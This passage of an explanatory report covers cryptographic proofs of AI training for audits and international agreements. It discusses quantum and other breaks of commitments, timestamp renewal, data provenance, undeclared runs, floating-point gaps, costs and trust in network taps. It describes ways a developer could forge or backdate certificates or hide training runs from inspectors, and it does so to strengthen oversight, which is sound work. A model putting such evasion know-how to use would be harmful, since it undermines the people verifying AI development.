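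CIRG's advice also applies to proofs of training. CIRG recommends high security levels, combinations of schemes based on different mathematics, and designs that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. A developer could combine schemes by proving the same statement twice, once with a proof based on hash functions and once with a proof based on lattices. A cheat would have to defeat both proofs, provided the developer could show that they concern the same data. But the data would stay secret only if neither scheme leaked it.

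### The official warnings of December 2026

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, advised the owners and suppliers of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, it issued a joint statement with CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies said AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

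British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are withholding their methods and intend to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

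*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the US government has not said which systems the discoveries affect. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the published statements whether the discoveries affect any commitment or proof of training.

### Which proofs remain credible after a break

Suppose that a developer publishes a certificate in 2027 whose security depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and that someone learns to compute them in 2032. From then on, anyone with the method can forge certificates that pass every check for training runs that never took place. The 2027 certificate is still good evidence, because nobody could have forged it at the time. But the auditor has to know that it dates from 2027, because a developer could forge a certificate in 2033 and backdate it.

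Evidence of the date therefore has to come from someone other than the developer. An auditor could keep its own copy from 2027, or the developer could have published a hash of the certificate in a newspaper or in a public log that others maintain. Without such a record, even a genuine certificate loses its value as evidence once the assumption is broken.

The day of the break can be hard to establish too. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses in the months before December 2026, told the US government before the public, and are not publishing exact dates of discovery. Someone else could have found them earlier and kept quiet. A cautious auditor would therefore count from the earliest time anyone could plausibly have known the method, which may be years before the announcement.

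An old certificate with a reliable date still loses some of its uses. It proves something about the weights inside a commitment, and after the break, the developer can open it to any other weights. The auditor can connect the certificate to a particular model only if the developer opened the commitment, or proved the match, before the break. New audits of old data fail for the same reason. ZkAudit lets people propose questions long after the developer committed to its dataset. If the commitment no longer fixes one dataset, the answer proves nothing, even if the developer uses a new, secure proof system.

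A large quantum computer could compute the setup secret a for KZG commitments from the published value gᵃ. The commitments would then fail as if the secret had leaked, even if the participants had destroyed their shares of it.

In a live audit such as Confidential-DPproof, outsiders have only the auditor's signed statement. If the auditor signed it with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme, someone with a quantum computer could forge a statement with the auditor's signature and any date, even if the audit itself had no flaw.

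### What happens to secrets

Breaking an assumption can compromise the secrecy of records made before the break. Someone who saved a record in 2027 can attack it in 2032, and the developer can do nothing about the copy. Tsai quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

A quantum attack would not reveal the values inside Pedersen commitments, because their hiding property needs no computational assumption. The weights behind a zkLLMPoT certificate would therefore stay secret, even though the attack would let the developer lie about them.

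Hash-based commitments hide a file almost as well if the random number r is much longer than the output and the hash function behaves like a random one, because nearly every candidate file then has some r that produces the same commitment. With a 256-bit r, an attacker who suspected the right file could confirm the guess by searching for r, but the search would take about 2¹²⁸ steps even with Grover's algorithm.

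The vulnerable commitments are those whose *binding* property needs no assumption, because their hiding property must then depend on a hard problem. A colouring proof made with such commitments stays sound forever, but anyone who breaks the hiding property can read the colours from a saved record and use them to recover the data.

A designer must therefore choose whether hiding or binding should survive a break. Medical records in a training set may remain sensitive for as long as the patients live, but a certificate matters mainly while the model is in use. An auditor can also protect old certificates by keeping dated copies, but has no similar way to protect old secrets. It is usually better to make hiding unconditional and let binding depend on an assumption, as Pedersen commitments do.

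| System | Assumption most at risk | Proofs made after quantum computers arrive | Secrecy of earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | Discrete logarithms | Can be false | Survives |
| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | Discrete logarithms | Can be false | Survives where the commitments include a random factor |
| ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues), with KZG | Pairings | Can be false | Depends on the random values in its commitments and proofs |
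| Sharma's system | Pairings and discrete logarithms | Can be false | Record labels already allow guessing |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Hash function | No known break, but a smaller margin | Depends on the hash function |
| Logistic regression proof (Garg and colleagues) | Hash function | No known break, but a smaller margin | Depends on the hash function |
| Regression proof (Ray and El Jazmi) | Hash function | No known break, but a smaller margin | The verifier already has the data |
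| Confidential-DPproof (Shamsabadi and colleagues) | The auditor's signature, for outsiders | The auditor's own check still works if the seed and the secret strings are sound | Depends on how the parties created their secret strings |
| Colouring proof with unconditional binding | The one-way function behind the commitments | Sound | Lost if the function fails |

The last column of the table covers only what the certificate reveals. A developer also stores its data and sends it between data centres, usually in encrypted form. If the keys for that encryption were established using RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker who recorded the traffic could one day use a quantum computer to read the training data, without needing the certificate.

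For Confidential-DPproof, the answer depends on how the developer and the auditor receive their matching strings M and K. Protocols for this usually build on *oblivious transfer* (entry 11 of the catalogue), in which a receiver obtains one of two messages without the sender learning which. The construction that Vercauteren and colleagues cite relies on entry 18, a Diffie–Hellman problem that Shor's algorithm solves. An auditor who kept a record of such a session might later recover the developer's secret bits. Designers can avoid this by basing this step on lattice problems.

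### Renewing a dated record

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described in 1991 how a service could date a digital document without reading it. The client sends a hash of the document, and the service adds the time, links the entry to earlier ones and signs the result. To backdate a document, someone would have to change the chain of entries, and other clients have copies of it. From 1995, a company using the method published a weekly hash of its records in the *New York Times*.

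A timestamp of this kind depends on a signature and a hash function, so it ages like the certificate. With Dave Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed a remedy in 1993. Before the old methods fail, the owner has the document and its old timestamp dated again with newer ones. For a training certificate, the steps could be:

1. In 2027, a service dates the certificate with an elliptic-curve signature.
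2. In 2030, while such signatures are still secure, a second service dates the certificate and the first timestamp together, using a post-quantum signature.
3. In 2035, after quantum computers have broken elliptic curves, an auditor checks the newer timestamp. It shows that the older one existed in 2030, when nobody could have forged it.

The auditor can then trust the 2027 date. If the owner had waited until 2035 to renew, the new timestamp would have shown only that the old one existed by 2035, and a forger could have made the old one just a week earlier.

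The *Evidence Record Syntax*, an internet standard from 2007, describes two kinds of renewal. If only the service's signature is becoming weak, the owner can just have the old timestamp timestamped again. If the hash function is becoming weak, the owner must also hash the original document with a new function, because someone might soon find a different document that matches the old hash. For example, anyone who had timestamped a file using SHA-1 needed to do this before 2017.

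The developer must commit to the same data again with a new scheme before the old one fails, because renewing the date of a certificate does not repair the commitments inside it. LINCOS, a storage system published by Johannes Braun, Johannes Buchmann and colleagues in 2017, handles this. The owner makes a new commitment that covers the data, the old commitment and the random number that opens it, and then has the new commitment dated. The timestamp service sees only commitments that hide their contents unconditionally, so it learns nothing about the data.

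When the owner later opens the newest commitment, a verifier can follow the chain back to the first. A developer that wanted to keep its dataset secret would have to prove in zero knowledge that each link was correct, which means computing the old commitment inside the proof. The computation required would grow with the size of the dataset, and the developer would need to have kept every byte of the data.

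## What a sound proof leaves unproved

If every hardness assumption behind a proof of training holds for as long as anyone relies on the certificate, the auditor knows that the declared procedure, applied to the committed data, produces the committed weights. The auditor still does not know where the data came from or what else the developer has trained. Most systems also prove a fixed-point version of the training, while real runs use floating-point numbers. For a frontier model, proving every step would take far more computation than the run itself.

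### Where the data came from

A commitment fixes a file from the moment the developer publishes it. It gives no evidence about the file's earlier history, such as who collected the records, whether they are genuine, or whether their owners agreed to their use. If half the loan applications in a dataset are fictitious, a sound proof will still show, correctly, that the model came from that dataset.

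Proofs of training usually assume that the committed dataset is authentic. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) propose a certificate of a model's quality, based on how much its loss on the training data rises when the prover repeatedly makes small changes to the weights. A model whose loss rises steeply tends to do worse on new data. For the image network VGG-11, their proof takes 89 minutes, while proving 150 passes through the training data step by step would take an estimated 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. But the certificate means little if the developer can choose the data to suit the model. They therefore exclude forged datasets from their threat model, and note that existing work on proofs of training also assumes the data is authentic.

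Tan and colleagues suggest outside authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs as ways to justify it. A hospital, for example, could sign every record it releases, and the developer could prove in zero knowledge that each record in its dataset has a valid signature. The auditor would then rely on the hospital to sign only genuine records, and on the hardness assumption behind the signatures. Language models learn largely from web pages, few of which are signed by their authors.

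Claims about what a dataset contains also depend on how the developer and auditor define a match. In Liu and Sharma's system, the record of a training run includes a short fingerprint of every sequence of a fixed number of tokens, so anyone can check for a passage. A translation or paraphrase has different fingerprints, so a negative result does not rule one out.

For broader claims, such as "less than 1% of the data is medical", Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would run a public classifier on a random sample of records and prove how many it flags. The auditor then learns about the data only through the classifier's output. If the classifier misses a fifth of medical records and never flags anything else, a result of 0.8% means the true share is about 1%.

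### Runs that nobody declared

A developer can prove that a particular run took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, but it cannot prove in the same way that it carried out no other run. The relation covers only the data, weights and procedure in the certificate, and no hidden input could show that the developer's other computers were idle.

The operation count begins at the declared starting weights, so it leaves out any earlier training that produced them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a way to check where the starting weights came from, but say it still lacks exact rules for how developers generate and record those weights.

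*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that governments look for undeclared training runs by tracking AI chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every run, so inspectors could match each saved copy to a declared one. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so nobody could assemble a large cluster in secret. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of a company's chips held weights from an undeclared run, a random sample of 460 would include at least one of them with 99% probability.

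By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme requires, and governments might be unable to locate some of them. Inspectors could therefore miss any training run small enough to fit on those chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of an inspector into four tasks:

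- Check that the declared runs happened as described.
- Check that the declared models, data and code meet the rules.
- Check that known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- Check that nobody has a hidden data centre.

A proof of training helps with declared runs, but a violator needs to get past only one of the four checks, so the whole scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. At known data centres, inspectors could compare power use or network traffic with what the declared runs should need. To find hidden data centres, they would depend on chip tracking, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, which suggests how many people might have to keep quiet about a similar secret run. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce that number.

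### The arithmetic of real processors

Graphics processors store a *floating-point* number as a few significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Both results follow the rules, but they differ because the numbers were added in a different order.

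Large models commonly use a 16-bit format called BF16, which has between two and three significant decimal digits, and store running totals in a 32-bit format. Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so all the provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers.

The proof matches the training if the developer also trains in fixed point, as in ZKBoost. Otherwise it describes a calculation close to the one the processors carried out. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge this in their soundness statement, which holds "under quantization/approximation tolerances". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the gap acceptable for running a finished model, but not for training, where the auditor wants to know what the processors did. A difference in one training step also affects all the later ones.

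Designers can instead write the floating-point rules as equations between whole numbers. They split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, then write equations for multiplying, adding and rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

Floating-point arithmetic also rules out a fast way to check matrix multiplication, which Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s. To check that the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, is C, the verifier picks a random list r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, computing the product takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications, while the check takes about 800 million. With floating-point numbers, the two sides of the comparison add their terms in different orders and can round differently, so a correct product can fail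 the check. Training with whole numbers would avoid the problem, but no frontier model uses them for all of its main training phase.

Su and colleagues set the rounding tolerance for a rerun by measuring how much honest reruns differ across processors. OVIG then accepts any gradients within that range. In their tests with fixed settings, the range excluded fewer than 0.5% of honest results. The checks added 14.3% to the computation. But staying within a measured tolerance does not prove that the training was correct, and OVIG is not designed to detect changes too small to show up in the gradients.

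### What proving costs

Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic methods were too inefficient for cutting-edge training runs. In 2025, Baker and colleagues put the overhead at about 500,000-fold, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that overhead, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion. Even at the thousandfold overhead of VeriLoRA, which covers only adapters, it would cost about $100 billion.

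Balan and colleagues point out that existing proofs of training hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, because the auditor's checking program contains it. A developer who considers the procedure a trade secret might refuse such an audit even if the proof cost nothing.

The reported performance of existing systems is also hard to confirm. When Liang and colleagues looked for earlier proofs of training and of private training to compare with theirs, only the logistic regression system by Garg and colleagues had a public implementation.

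Rerunning the training takes much less time than proving it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the developer records some of the rounding decisions made during training, so that an auditor with a different processor can reproduce the result. Training and auditing took 6 seconds per step on a VGG-11 task like the one that takes Kaizen 22 minutes per step. But the auditor has to see the data, and everyone else has to trust the auditor.

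### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues replied to the governance analyses in June 2026. They argued that existing proofs are impractical because they cover every operation and use the wrong arithmetic, and that neither is necessary. Their design is for dense pre-training, the main training phase of a model that uses all its weights for every token. It would work as follows:

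1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash of the dataset, the initial weights and a detailed specification of the training. It can add limits, such as a maximum number of operations. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one training step on them correctly.
3. During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step and publishes the Merkle roots in a chain.
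4. A device on the network, called a *tap*, separately hashes the messages between servers.
5. Once the records are final, the auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps and values to check.
6. The developer reruns the chosen steps and proves that the sampled values follow from one another and match both sets of hashes.

Keeping the specification secret throughout answers the objection about trade secrets. The auditor sees only a hash of it, although the auditor can still work out the number of layers and the rough size of the model. Without the tap, every record of the run would come from the developer.

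The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine that handles floating-point arithmetic but does not repeat the training. For each large multiplication, it checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10⁻²⁰. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, sampling reduces the work for one step from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations to 2.6 × 10¹³. Proving the step would then take about 7 hours on 1,024 graphics processors, cost about $14,000, and produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

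To enforce a limit on computation, each step's proof adds the operations in that step to a running total and checks that the total is still below the published limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the claim that a run stayed within the limit to need far fewer checks than most claims, because a larger model, more data or more steps would each leave a mismatch in the commitments or the network record. They estimate a cost of $15,000 to $25,000 for the whole run.

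Proving all 100,000 steps of a run at 7 hours each would take 80 years on the same processors, so the auditor has to sample steps too. If 1% of the steps were wrong and the auditor checked 1,000, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all the wrong ones, assuming it recognised any it checked. If only one step were wrong, the auditor would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as "detection-grade, not universal". It is much weaker than 128 bits of security, and a stronger hash function would not improve it.

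The 2–10% they give for the developer's overhead is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 5 × 10⁵. Much of the saving comes from checking a small part of the run. Their estimates for a $100 million run are:

| Item | Share of the training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projected |
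| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Projected |
| Producing the proofs | About 0.3% | Projected |

The measurements used eight processors and one method of dividing the work among them. Another common method splits each layer across several processors, and with that method, the settings that made training repeatable reduced communication speed by at least 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of this loss.

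The estimate of 0.3% for proofs covers thousands of small checks but only ten complete steps. Checking 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The estimate also assumes that each processor can handle a million equations per second, which the paper says may be optimistic.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, and compare this with six to ten years for specially designed chips. They list thirteen open problems and consider three of them critical:

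- making the gradient calculation for attention layers, which causes most of the cost of repeatability, run repeatably with less than 5% extra time
- matching the messages on the network to the numbers in the developer's commitments
- proving a gradient calculation for a language model with at least a million weights in the processors' own arithmetic

Kaizen and zkDL can already prove gradient calculations for networks with 10 million weights, but only in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the floating-point version their highest-risk milestone, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

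Hardware errors are another open problem. Processors occasionally give a wrong result without warning, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. An auditor could not tell such an error from a deliberate change. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers increasingly rely on all three.

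### Recording and replaying a run

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses*, from September 2026, gives up more of the cryptographic guarantee but has a working implementation. A program running alongside the training records a fingerprint of the weights, the optimiser's memory and the data at every update. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an early record without changing all the later ones. The program also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random after it has recorded their results, and compares the new results with the recorded ones.

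Hashing all the weights at every update would take too long, so the program first reduces them to a much smaller set of weighted sums. Suppose a model has the weights 2, −1 and 3, and the program multiplies them by ⅓, ⅔ and ⅔ and adds the results to get 2. Changing any one weight changes the sum, so a change that leaves it at 2 must affect at least two weights. Liu and Sharma prove more generally that any change that leaves several random sums the same must affect many weights. This makes the change easier to detect by checking a few weights at random.

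The system was tested on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. Training the largest, whose weights were split across two processors, took at most 19% longer than usual and used at most 11% more memory. These figures are measurements, unlike most of those for the frontier design, but Llama 3.1 405B is 200 times as large as the largest model tested.

Random replay, like random proofs, can easily miss a small number of wrong updates. It would miss a single wrong update 99% of the time, but the chance of missing all of 500 wrong updates is below 1%. To stop a developer from repeating a run until the checks miss every wrong update, the auditor allows one attempt per registered run and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

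The replays run on the developer's computers, so the auditor needs a reason to believe that the recording program is the original one. A zero-knowledge virtual machine could provide this evidence, but it would be slow. Liu and Sharma instead use a faster method: they put secret keys in the program and scramble its code to hide them. They call it an "engineering assumption" that the developer cannot imitate the program, extract its code, or modify it without spoiling the record.

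This scrambling belongs to *white-box cryptography*, a field that Stanley Chow and colleagues founded in 2002 with a way to hide a cipher's key inside a program. Two years later, Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi broke the group's first white-box design for the AES cipher. Waters and Wu's proof system instead uses obfuscation that cryptographers have derived from falsifiable assumptions.

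### Assumptions about equipment and people

All these designs use hash functions or signatures, so they need some hardness assumptions. They also depend on facts about machines and people:

| Design | What the auditor has to assume besides hard problems |
|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The tap is genuine, sees all the traffic between servers, and keeps its secret key safe. The training is exactly repeatable. The developer keeps everything it may have to reveal. |
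| Liu and Sharma | Nobody can copy, imitate or alter the recording program. The auditor has the model's full initial state. |
| Su and colleagues | Most members of the auditing committee are honest. Someone measured the tolerance honestly. Everyone acts in their own financial interest. |
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* | The auditor reruns the training honestly and keeps the data confidential. |
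| Shavit | The software that saves the weights works as intended on every chip. Governments know where the chips are. |

Even when it works correctly, the tap cannot capture traffic between processors inside the same server. Baker and colleagues add that a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also accept a cheaper version, a network card that signs its own records, but an auditor who relied on it would have to trust the card's manufacturer.

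The 2013 catalogue includes none of these assumptions, and a longer list of hard problems would not include them either. Discrete logarithms are equally hard in every data centre, but a tap may be genuine in one data centre and counterfeit in another. Reductions cannot support these assumptions, because a program that solved a lattice problem would not reveal whether someone had opened the tap's casing.

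The evidence for such assumptions comes from inspections and from the record of similar devices. Baker and colleagues call that record "mixed at best". In one of their examples, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel also counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies.

Developers have reason to distrust the equipment too, since a tap could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides agree on a simple, open design, supervise its manufacture, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. If each AI chip needed its own device, manufacturers would have to produce millions. Using one per server rack would require far fewer devices but leave more room for undeclared work.
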